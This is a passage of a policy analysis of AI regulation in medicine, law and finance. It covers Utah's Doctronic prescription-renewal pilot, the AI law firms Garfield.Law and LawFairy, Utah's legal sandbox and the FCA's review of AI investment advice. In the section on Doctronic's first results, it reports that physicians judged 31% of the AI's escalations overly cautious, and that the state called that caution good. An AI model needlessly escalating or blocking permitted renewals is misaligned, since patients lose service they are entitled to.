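The first phase is legally close to a doctor using AI as a tool, because a physician approves every renewal. Patients would receive drugs on the AI's decision alone only in the second phase. A physician who reviewed the lisinopril renewal a day later could still phone the patient, but the patient might already have collected the tablets.

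### Who answers for a bad renewal

Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the state's licensing laws, agreed not to take action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the terms of the agreement. It also agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals.

The promised protection from discipline applies only to physicians who do not deal directly with the patient or another healthcare provider. A physician who phoned the patient about her potassium could therefore lose it, while one who never looked at her case would keep it. This gives physicians a reason to stay uninvolved, similar to the incentive Arlen and MacLeod objected to in liability rules that let an organisation escape responsibility by giving up control.

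The agreement waives no legal remedy for anyone the AI harms, so patients can still sue. It makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Doctronic must also tell each patient that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. It must give patients its name and contact details, so an injured patient should have little trouble finding the company.

Doctronic also indemnifies the two state offices and their staff. If a patient sued the Office for allowing the pilot, Doctronic would have to cover the cost. The indemnity protects taxpayers only as far as Doctronic can pay, and it gives the patient no extra source of money. The agreement requires the company to have adequate "financial resources" but sets no minimum level of insurance. Iowa's failed bill would have required both insurance and a bond.

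A right to sue is also less useful if nobody knows what the defendant owed. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, explained in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems it causes. She said courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought the question to court.

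Injured patients could also have trouble proving their case, because the agreement exempts the AI from the usual duty of telehealth providers to create medical records and make them available to patients. Schedule B provides for a log of every decision the system makes, but a patient might have to file a formal claim to obtain it.

### How Doctronic changed its terms

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. For the first months of the pilot, however, its terms of service disclaimed any liability for malpractice. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, raised this problem in March. A malpractice policy pays only what the insured company legally owes, so if a court had upheld the terms, the policy might have paid almost nothing.

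State officials took a similar view in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026), reasoning that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. They asked for changes to the terms, which Doctronic has since revised.

| Subject | Terms that the state reviewed | What the state asked for | Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, revised |
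|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | The company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" | Remove the clause | The clause is gone |
| Doctor–patient relationship | None | Remove the denial for renewals | The patient has one with the named physician |
| Cap on damages | $200 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | Lift the cap for renewals | The limits of the applicable insurance |

The new cap is far better for patients than the previous $200 limit, but the terms do not disclose the insurance limits. One fault that harmed many patients could exhaust the insurance. Patients could not then claim against the company's other assets unless the law overrides the cap. As in Shavell's model, Doctronic's incentive to be careful would depend mostly on how closely its insurer inspects it.

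The revised terms also count each renewal as the named physician's practice of medicine, even if that physician never reviews it. In the later phases, a patient could therefore sue a physician over a decision the AI made alone, even though the licensing division had promised not to discipline the physician for it. The cap protects the company and does not mention the physician, so the patient's lawyer would have good reason to sue both.

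Doctronic's terms, like OpenAI's, require private arbitration for most disputes unless the user opts out within 30 days, and they bar class actions. Arbitrators' decisions do not bind courts, so if most claims go to arbitration, the question Mello raised may remain unsettled for a long time.

Doctronic now offers both an ordinary health chatbot and a prescription renewal service with professional liability. A patient who asks the free chatbot whether she should keep taking lisinopril has no doctor–patient relationship, and the terms cap her claim at $200 unless she has paid for something. If she uses the renewal service for the same drug, she has a named physician and access to insurance. Comparing the two services could not isolate the effect of liability, because the renewal service also has a narrower task and more human review.

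The change of terms is a rare case of a company taking on more liability while its AI was already in use. But it cannot show whether liability improves safety, because physicians approved every renewal before and after the change, and the state requested other safeguards at the same time.

### The first five months of results

Doctronic's figures for the first five months came out in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare reported them as percentages without case counts and warned that the sample was small. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI escalated a case on clinical grounds, physicians judged the escalation appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious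 31% of the time.

The 97% figure is generous because it counts renewals that either physician approved. Out of every 100 renewals that the AI recommended, the first physician approved 91 and questioned nine, and the second physician cleared about six of those nine. No second physician reviewed the other 91, and one might have questioned some of them, so the share that two physicians would both have approved is at most 91% and probably lower.

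The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the AI had collected. If the AI did not collect a high potassium result, the physician reading its notes might not see it either, and the two would agree on a dangerous renewal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reported that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging evidence that the AI assesses a file much as a doctor does, but the agreement rate is of little use for detecting information missing from the file.

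Agreement rates also do not measure harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. But the company has to report only the bad outcomes it learns of. If the patient on lisinopril were admitted to a hospital with a disturbed heart rhythm, the hospital might never learn that Doctronic had renewed her prescription.

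Even with complete reporting, the first phase would be too small to show much about safety. If none of its 250 patients were harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual rule of thumb. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no serious harm among 250 patients. Physicians also approved every renewal, so a record without harm would reflect their work as well as the AI's.

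The evidence from before the launch concerned diagnosing new complaints, which requires different information from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its AI and the clinician chose the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and had matching treatment plans in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

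The state presentation described the AI's excess caution as good. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might save patients a needless wait, but the AI could also approve some renewals it had rightly escalated before. The 91% agreement rate would not automatically apply to the retuned system.

It is also unknown whether the service improves anyone's health. Supporters point to an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, the other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including its cost, so easier renewals could address only part of the problem. The Office had heard anecdotes that the service was convenient because it works at night and in several languages, but had no robust evidence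 of benefit.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects and new interactions and decide whether the drug still works. Without that check, they warned, a patient may spend years on an outdated treatment.

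The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office refused the next day. They replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the Office could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that the board had bypassed the state's open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

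The state and the board were partly arguing about different things. Physician approval addresses the board's safety concern for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to move beyond that phase. The state did not explain what evidence would justify moving beyond it, though it invited the board to review data and future proposals. The two have since set up a joint working group.

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, added its objections in a letter to the board. It argued that agreement between the AI and physicians does not show that the AI is safe to use alone. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed studies of missed problems, medication errors and unequal effects on disadvantaged patients. It also said liability for harm was unresolved and asked for clear lines of responsibility before physician review is reduced.

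Like the AMA, the College represents doctors whose work the AI could replace, but its point about agreement rates is sound. It also warned that physicians may trust the AI too much, a concern that also weakens the case for physician review. If Doctronic's reviewers saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, some of the 91% agreement may have come from reviewers deferring to the AI.

### Missing records and riskier drugs

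Critics had also objected that the AI could renew prescriptions without seeing a patient's full medical record. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that records matter most for long-term conditions, the kind Doctronic's service handles, but decided not to require access to them. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

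The Office also argued that conventional care often falls short of the standard critics wanted for the AI. Covering doctors may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor. However, the Office conceded that pharmacists and emergency doctors have other sources of information, such as talking to the patient in person or doing a physical examination.

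It recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage a patient, on her first or second visit, to share her records or accept a free video appointment. If she declined, Doctronic would record her reason and could still renew the drug. For the patient on lisinopril, the outcome could depend on whether she agreed to share the record containing her potassium result.

The memorandum justified this partly by stating that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes lisinopril, metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and doctors normally order periodic blood tests for patients on all three.

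For some drugs the Office did propose stricter rules:

- Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.
- Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days.
- Patients who take prednisone long term would see a physician after 60 days and then every quarter.
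- Patients on the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone would need a recent blood test, of a kind that includes potassium.

The Office did not propose the same test for lisinopril. The state later told the medical board that it had removed one drug from the list and improved the requirements on health records.

The Office could demand these changes without a lawsuit because Doctronic needs the Office's permission to operate. An ordinary chatbot company can give advice about flecainide without permission, so a state that wanted it to stop would probably have to find a law it had broken.

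### Where the Doctronic pilot stands

The pilot was still in its first phase in November 2026, according to Tanner. The later phases depend on patient numbers as well as safety, so this could reflect slow uptake, the state's caution or both. Utah has therefore not yet tested the pilot's unusual feature, renewals that no human approves in advance.

The agreement's initial term was 12 months from signing, so it ended in late October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, which the state has presumably granted, since the service was still running in November. That would give Doctronic until October 2027 at the latest to complete the remaining phases under this agreement.

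In March 2026, the *JAMA Health Forum* article criticised the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's results. The state has since published results and begun a third-party evaluation, which includes checking Doctronic's reported data. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave had found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit, but the Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

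According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah can suspend only its own rules, and its agreement leaves Doctronic subject to all federal law. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA's decision not to intervene, which could change under a new administration or after a serious injury.

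### Psychiatric drugs and first prescriptions

Utah has also approved a 12-month pilot in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the pilot by citing a shortage of mental health providers that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care. AI could already renew some psychiatric drugs, because Doctronic's list included common antidepressants. But a psychiatric patient's condition can change in ways that a dispensing record does not show. The Office's May memorandum describes a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can make the drug unsuitable.

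The AI in Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, can issue a first prescription. In a renewal, an earlier clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, but here the AI makes the initial choice, so an injured patient cannot trace the decision back to a doctor who examined her. The risk is limited because the pilot covers only acne and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

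Nolla's physicians step back sooner than Doctronic's.

| Physician review | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every case, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A sample of cases | 5–10% each month | Weekly |

The state also changed its contract. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) starts the 12 months when Nolla's service becomes available, so the company does not lose time between signing and launch. The clause on patients' remedies is narrower than Doctronic's because it preserves the claims of people who are "physically harmed", while Doctronic's refers simply to harm. The clause might therefore be less help to a patient who paid for a useless cream or whose photographs leaked. She could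 still argue that the agreement leaves all other law in force and that a contract she never signed cannot take away her claim.

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that August AI also has a pilot, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have joined the state's programme. The state has asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 more proposals. Mello, who considered most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot low-risk, had warned that approving one use of AI in healthcare can quickly lead to much wider use than anyone had planned.

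Other states may follow Utah. Arizona and Texas have AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one when Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona.

### A licence for AI after a residency

Sandbox agreements expire, so Utah needs a permanent system if it wants these services to continue. Its presentation to the medical board offered four candidate models:

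- **Collaborative practice.** The AI works under a physician's oversight.
- **Physician licensure.** The AI completes training that the FDA evaluates and a "digital residency" that the state monitors. The licensing division can then take enforcement action against it, as it can against a doctor.
- **Clinical trial framework.** Regulators rely on evidence from structured, monitored trials.
- **Lifecycle management.** Regulators watch for harm, bias and declining performance for as long as the AI is in use.

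The state called these "hypotheses" and asked the board to help evaluate them. They could also be combined, for instance by requiring an AI to pass a clinical trial before its residency and monitoring it afterwards.

The residency model is based on medical training, in which new doctors treat patients under supervision that loosens as they gain experience. Doctronic's three phases already resemble a short residency in a single task. But a human doctor's licence covers all of medicine, and an AI's success at renewing blood pressure prescriptions would not show that it can treat depression. A licence limited to tested tasks would be closer to the AMA's idea of permission for a defined clinical role.

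Enforcement is harder to copy, because an AI cannot compensate anyone. Iowa's bill made the company liable, but Utah's presentation listed liability as a subject the state still had to examine. The model would also need the FDA to evaluate an AI's training, a much more active role than the agency has taken in the Doctronic pilot.

A licence would also have to cover model updates. A doctor remains the same person after residency, but a company can replace its model overnight and change every patient's treatment at once. Repeating a 250-patient phase for each update would be slow, but skipping it would leave patients with a system that nobody had supervised. One compromise would be to run each new version on the old version's logged cases and have physicians review every case where their decisions differed. That would catch many changes in the AI's judgment, but it would not reveal if the new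 version failed to ask patients a question that the old one had asked.

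## AI law firms and the legal services sandbox

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, has licensed two companies whose software does most of the legal work. It holds them to the same rules as every other law firm, whereas Utah had to suspend its licensing rules before an AI system could renew prescriptions. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reported that no other jurisdiction had followed England and Wales by April 2026.

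### How an AI-run firm gets a licence

English law licenses particular activities instead of the whole practice of law. According to a comparison of licensing systems in the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), a firm needs authorisation for "reserved" activities, but anyone may give ordinary legal advice. A general chatbot can therefore tell a plumber how to recover an unpaid bill without anybody's permission. A company that wants to conduct the court case for him needs a licence. (Immigration advice is an exception, because a separate statute restricts it to qualified or registered advisers.)

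The SRA has no special licence for AI. It asked Garfield.Law, the first applicant of this kind, how it would check its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. It approved the firm in May 2025, after eight months. Garfield is a liability-bearing intermediary because named solicitors are, according to the SRA, responsible for all of the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and because the firm must carry a minimum level of insurance.

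For a company, the minimum cover is £3 million per claim. The SRA's standard terms allow only a short list of exclusions, so insurers have little scope to add the AI exclusions now appearing in American policies. The cover is ample for one lost debt of £10,000, but an insurer might treat a software fault that affected many clients as a single claim, leaving them to share one limit.

### Garfield.Law's route from invoice to trial

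Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded Garfield to recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Young got the idea from his brother-in-law, a plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because going to court cost too much.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield pursues unpaid invoices. The client uploads the invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the legal time limit has passed, advises whether there is a claim, and looks up the debtor's company records for signs of insolvency. It then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before court action for £7.50. If the debtor disputes the bill, Garfield analyses the reply, asks the client for missing facts and drafts a response. It can then issue the claim, apply for judgment if the debtor does not respond, and prepare the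 documents for trial.

Garfield's client has to approve every step. This is a good check on the facts, which the client knows well, but a weak one on the law, because the client cannot tell whether Garfield has applied a time limit correctly. Other controls deal with legal errors. The system cannot propose case law, so it should not invent precedents, which courts have punished lawyers for citing. A conventional rule-based program has overall control of the language model. Young began by monitoring every document and planned to check only a sample later, but in April 2026 he told Thomas that a lawyer still checked documents written by a language model before they went out.

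Garfield's prices can pay for very little review by a solicitor. If a solicitor's time costs the firm £60 an hour, two minutes of review uses up the whole £2 fee for a reminder. The firm earns more once it issues a claim, because it then takes the fixed costs that court rules allow claimants to recover.

### LawFairy's encoded rules

The SRA authorised LawFairy in February 2026, and the service opened in April. It assesses eligibility under more than 55 immigration and nationality routes, according to LawFairy (2026). Its founder, Raj Panasar, a former corporate finance partner who learnt to code, turned the immigration rules into fixed decision paths, so the same facts always produce the same result. He prefers not to call this AI. The Law Gazette reports that the firm uses generative AI only for the interface.

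| | Garfield.Law | LawFairy |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Recovering debts of up to £10,000 | Assessing eligibility for visas, settlement and citizenship |
| Source of the legal result | Fixed rules control the process, and a language model helps draft documents | Fixed rules |
| Lawyer's part | Checks documents that a language model wrote | None in a routine assessment, but the client can bring in an adviser |
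| Price | £2 for a reminder, £7.50 for a letter before action | £149 for an eligibility report |

In Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, Panasar says the system needs no ongoing supervision because testers, including immigration lawyers, have run it thousands of times. He adds that the SRA and professional indemnity insurers were persuaded once they understood that the rules were built in and that they could audit each decision.

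LawFairy's clients can bring in a regulated adviser with one click. The system also flags questions that require judgment, such as whether an applicant's account is credible. For complex matters, it prepares a case file and transfers it to a traditional law firm, according to Global Legal Post's *SRA authorises new AI-powered law firm LawFairy*. If the file contains a mistake that the second firm misses, the client may have a claim against both firms.

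Fixed rules prevent random errors, but a mistake in one rule would give the same wrong answer to everyone with the same facts. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, says the system may also fail to detect that a case involves an exception or an official's discretion. Nothing would then trigger a referral to a human. Even correct rules can't help a client who describes her situation wrongly, as many people did in the chatbot experiment by Bean and colleagues.

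### The record since authorisation

Garfield says that by mid-2026 its clients had started more than 600 claims and it had recovered or resolved over £500,000 for them, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. Young said in Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* that some users are law firms, and that 60% of those were chasing their own unpaid bills.

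The firm also reported its first win at trial. A freelance human resources consultant recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court and defeated a counterclaim, according to the Law Gazette. Garfield had helped with everything from the first letter to four witness statements and the trial bundle, and a human barrister argued the case. It depended on whether an oral agreement existed and what its terms were. The court has not published its judgment.

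LawFairy has a shorter record. It completed its first case for a consumer, a Swiss national who obtained a UK visa, about seven months after launch, according to *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026).

The two firms and the SRA do not appear to have published any figures on errors, complaints or enforcement. Even if Garfield had handled 600 claims without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as 1 in 200. The £500,000 figure has no comparison group, and some debtors would have paid after any reminder. The figure also does not cover people who received a letter for money they did not owe. The firm generally owes them no duty of care because they are not its clients.

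The AI errors that have come to light in English courts involve conventional lawyers. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), the large law firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court by relying on AI search results, then referred itself to the SRA. Such cases do not show that Garfield is safer, because a judge can look up a false citation, but no outsider will notice if a system wrongly advises a client to drop a good claim.

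A licence also protects clients only as far as the regulator uses its powers. *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law* (Rose, 2026) reports that a review found the SRA had the information it needed to act against PM Law Group, a conventional legal business, long before the group collapsed.

### Whether a lawyer should still check

Young told Thomas that lawyers reviewing Garfield's documents rarely change anything, and that the human in the loop might soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". The formula for human review in the section on experiments shows when that would be true. If 99% of documents are correct and the reviewer fixes half of the faulty ones, review lowers accuracy when the reviewer introduces errors into more than about 0.5% of the correct ones.

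If Garfield's lawyers rarely change the documents, the documents may be good or the lawyers may have stopped reading closely. Garfield could test this by planting errors in some documents and counting how many its lawyers catch. The type of mistake also matters, because a clumsy edit may do no harm while a claim against the wrong company can fail. Young also has a commercial reason to drop a check that can cost as much as the letter.

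Lund questions whether complaints and redress systems are ready for disputes over mistakes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgment. England partly addresses compensation by letting clients claim against an insured firm. Individuals and very small businesses can also complain to the Legal Ombudsman without going to court. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, insisted in October 2026 that they remain accountable when they use AI, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*.

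Lund's concern applies more strongly to professional discipline. A tribunal can punish a solicitor who ignored a warning, but a solicitor who tested the system properly and never saw the case may have done nothing wrong. The SRA could restrict the firm's licence instead. If Garfield stops checking documents, its work may become more accurate on average, but its clients may find it harder to show whose judgment failed.

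### Utah's legal services sandbox

Utah has tried a much wider range of legal services, mostly before today's AI existed. Its Supreme Court opened a sandbox in August 2020, separate from the one the state's AI office runs, and the pilot is due to end in 2027. The main evidence on it is *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025), produced with IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that had also published the model Utah adapted.

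The sandbox was open to businesses that non-lawyers owned or invested in, and to businesses that would provide legal help through non-lawyers or software, but not to ordinary law firms. It graded services by how much a lawyer was involved, on the assumption that less involvement meant more risk. Cornett and colleagues explain that the sandbox later renamed its "risk" levels "innovation" levels because the new word sounded less negative.

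| Level | Who does the legal work | Businesses authorised, January 2024 | Services delivered by January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lawyers, in a business that shares ownership or fees with non-lawyers | 37 | 32,316 |
| Moderate | Non-lawyers or software, with oversight by a Utah lawyer | 14 | 43,900 |
| High | Non-lawyers or software, with little or no involvement by a lawyer | 0 | 0 |

One business at the high level was authorised but withdrew before launching, so the sandbox produced no evidence about legal software that works without a lawyer.

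The regulator counted three kinds of harm to clients:

- an inaccurate or inappropriate legal result;
- failure to exercise a legal right, through ignorance or bad advice;
- buying an unnecessary or inappropriate service.

IAALS's original model also counted paying too much and never seeking legal help as harms. Utah left both out, although strict licensing can itself cause people to go without help.

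By January 2024, the sandbox had recorded 76,216 services and 14 complaints. Nine of the complaints concerned one of the three harms, or one per 8,468 services. (The evaluation reports one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, but 14 complaints works out to one per 5,444.) In 2021, IAALS's *Data from Utah's Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm* reported one harm-related complaint per 1,500 services. That rate was based on only two complaints, so the later drop is weak evidence that services became safer.

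It is impossible to tell how many of the 76,216 services were delivered by software, because the sandbox counted software together with people. One category, lawyers and document-completion software, accounted for 79% of services. Another, human non-lawyers and other software, accounted for most or all of the rest. The last separate figure for software is from 2021, when software with some lawyer involvement had delivered more than 550 of about 3,000 services.

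Only three moderate-level businesses had software-based services: 1Law, which handles personal injury and other matters; Superlegal, which reviews contracts; and Rasa Legal, which helps people clear criminal records and has since left. Superlegal tells customers that it is part of the pilot and may use AI. It also invites them to send feedback to the court's committee, so clients who know that something has gone wrong can report it there.

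### Why complaints miss legal harm

Many clients never find out that something has gone wrong. End-of-life planning, which includes wills, was the sandbox's largest category in most of its early months, and a badly drafted will may cause no trouble until the client has died. If a service wrongly tells a tenant that she has no claim, she may never learn that she was owed money. If one harmed client in 100 complained, nine complaints would mean 900 harmed clients, or one for every 85 services. Nobody knows what share of harmed clients actually complain, and there is no comparable rate for ordinary lawyers.

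Audits can find mistakes that clients miss. In a sandbox audit, two lawyers independently read 20 anonymised files. The sandbox carried out only three audits in the study period, all of moderate-level businesses. The auditors found no substantial harm and judged the services at least satisfactory. This is mildly reassuring, but finding no errors in 20 files is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. From 2023 the court also required businesses to ask clients whether they would recommend the service, which measures satisfaction more than legal quality.

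In January 2026, a working group of the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform concluded that the sandbox's experience did not support relying on complaints alone. It also warned that vetting and audits take a lot of work and are hard to scale. The sandbox had two full-time staff for most of its life, and an audit cost the business $2,000, or $100 a file. Spot checks at that price are realistic for a service that drafts wills, but not for most of Garfield's £2 letters.

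### Owning a law firm or pairing with one

Most American states bar non-lawyers from owning law firms or sharing their fees. Arizona has abolished that rule and authorises "alternative business structures", firms that provide legal services and have non-lawyers among their owners or decision-makers. An AI company could therefore own the firm that is responsible to the client, so the business that pays for a mistake could also correct the software, as Digital Diagnostics can in medicine. The reform changes who may own a law firm but does not itself allow software to practise law. It also adds to the work of Arizona's regulator, which has many applicants to vet.

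Where the ban remains, some companies get around it by setting up a software company and a separate law firm that work together. Norm Ai and Norm Law appear to be such a pair. The client hires the law firm, which owes her professional duties, and the law firm pays the software company for its technology.

This arrangement can leave the law firm with the liability and the software company with most of the money. Suppose clients pay the law firm $1 million a year and it passes $800,000 to the software company. An injured client can sue the law firm, but she has no contract with the software company, which received most of the fees. Malpractice insurance could pay her claim, but most American states do not require lawyers to carry it. Clients of England's AI firms are better protected in this respect.

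### People with no lawyer to go through

Comparing a chatbot with a careful lawyer makes sense only for people who could get a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. In Utah, creditors file nearly 22,000 lawsuits a year over medical debt, according to IAALS. For many defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is to ignore the claim and lose by default. Even an imperfect answer may help them if it persuades them to file a defence before the deadline.

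In an August 2026 draft report, the working group of the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform accepts much of this argument. It notes that advanced AI reached consumers directly, without its makers seeking the sandbox's permission. The draft would exempt legal software from the state's ban on unlicensed practice if the software warned users that it is not a lawyer, that it can make mistakes and that their conversations are not privileged.

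Other states are divided. Texas has kept its exemption for software with a clear disclaimer. Colorado has promised not to prosecute services for three years if they meet certain conditions, including oversight by a lawyer, but the promise excludes matters such as child custody and imprisonment. New York is considering a ban on legal advice from chatbots, which could shut down tools that help tenants deal with poor housing conditions and recover their deposits.

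Utah's proposal would leave users free to sue over bad advice. But the draft concedes that people who represent themselves may be unable to afford a lawsuit, so the users with the best case for direct access are the least likely to be compensated. Bad advice also burdens their opponents and the courts. One self-represented litigant in Arizona filed an AI-generated document with more than 1,000 invented or false statements.

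The proposed warning about privilege also points to an advantage of using a law firm, since what a client tells her lawyer is normally privileged. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that attorney–client privilege did not cover exchanges with Claude, because Claude is not an attorney. Other courts have protected litigants' use of AI under a separate rule for material prepared for a lawsuit. Until higher courts settle the matter, a person who tells a chatbot a damaging fact risks having her opponent obtain it.

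Garfield shows that a licensed, insured service can be cheap, but it serves people who are owed money. Its prices are low partly because the rules let claimants recover certain costs from debtors. People defending a claim have no debt to collect and may have no money to pay for help, so many who receive a letter from Garfield will probably ask a general chatbot to help them reply.

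## Financial advice inside and outside regulation

In England anyone may give ordinary legal advice, but a business that recommends particular investments generally needs a licence from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). General chatbots answer many of the same questions as licensed firms without having a licence. In July 2026 the FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, who drew on 140 written submissions, focus groups and a large survey. Mills (2026) concluded that the rules for licensed firms remain sound, but that the boundary between licensed and unlicensed services is coming under strain.

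### What a licensed firm takes on

Suppose a woman has saved £60,000 for a house she plans to buy next year. She asks whether to put it into a particular share fund, follows the advice to do so, and loses £15,000 when the market falls. If the advice came from a licensed firm, it was probably unsuitable, because shares are too volatile for money she needs so soon. The firm is responsible for the advice whether a person or an AI system produced it.

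The firm's broadest obligation is the Consumer Duty, which requires it to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The firm's products must meet their needs and offer fair value, and its communications must help them make informed decisions. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty, but they can sue for losses caused by a breach of some more specific FCA rules, including the rule that a personal recommendation must be suitable.

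The Senior Managers Regime also makes individuals accountable. A firm sets out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for, and each manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in that area. If the firm's AI recommended share funds to hundreds of people about to buy houses, the FCA could ask the manager in charge how the firm had tested the system and why nobody had noticed the problem.

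Most customers with a grievance would complain to the firm instead of suing. If the firm rejects the complaint or takes more than eight weeks, the saver can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and its decision binds the firm if she accepts it. The most it could award was £445,000 for complaints it received in the year to March 2026. If the firm has failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay up to £85,000 for bad investment advice. Neither body covers market losses that follow sound advice.

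AI is also changing how people complain. From a small sample, the ombudsman service estimated that AI had probably contributed to as many as 35% of responses to its initial assessments, according to Regulation Tomorrow. AI helped some consumers make clearer arguments, but staff spent time checking AI-generated material. Economists expect firms to have a weak incentive to be careful when few harmed customers claim, so AI could strengthen that incentive if it helps more of them to do so.

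### Why Mills would keep the accountability rules

Freshfields (2026), a law firm, notes that the review proposes neither AI-specific regulation nor wholesale reform. Mills reasons that the existing rules concern results and apply whatever technology a firm uses. The firms that responded wanted to know how the rules apply to AI, and none argued for changing how senior managers are held accountable. Mills adds that personal accountability could restrain a firm that might otherwise treat fines as a cost of rapid growth.

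The FCA has a further reason to avoid detailed rules. In a June 2026 speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, it predicted that legislation would never keep up with the technology.

Mills assessed each set of rules against a five-step scale of autonomy. At the first two steps, people use AI as a tool or work alongside it, and most of the rules work well. The table covers the other three steps.

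| Rules | AI recommends, a person decides | AI prepares an action, a person authorises it | AI acts within limits, a person monitors it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works, if people challenge the AI | Oversight becomes harder | Meaningful human control is hard to prove |
| Consumer Duty | Works, with some questions about personalised products | Consent and understanding are harder to prove | Good outcomes are hard to prove |
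| Boundary of regulation | Unregulated tools start to resemble regulated services | Important influences on decisions may be unregulated | The boundary may miss the companies with most influence |

These are Mills's judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that the regulatory boundary needs attention first, because a chatbot that only recommends investments already tests it, while the accountability rules are seriously strained only when AI starts to act.

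### Depending on a model's developer

Even where the accountability rules work, firms told Mills they expect to remain responsible for results with limited knowledge of the models they buy and limited control over them. Suppose the house buyer's adviser uses an outside developer's model, and an update makes the model give less weight to when a customer needs her money. The senior manager is still accountable, but may not know the model has changed until customers complain. Mills warns that it will become harder to trace the source of such errors and to show that a manager took reasonable steps.

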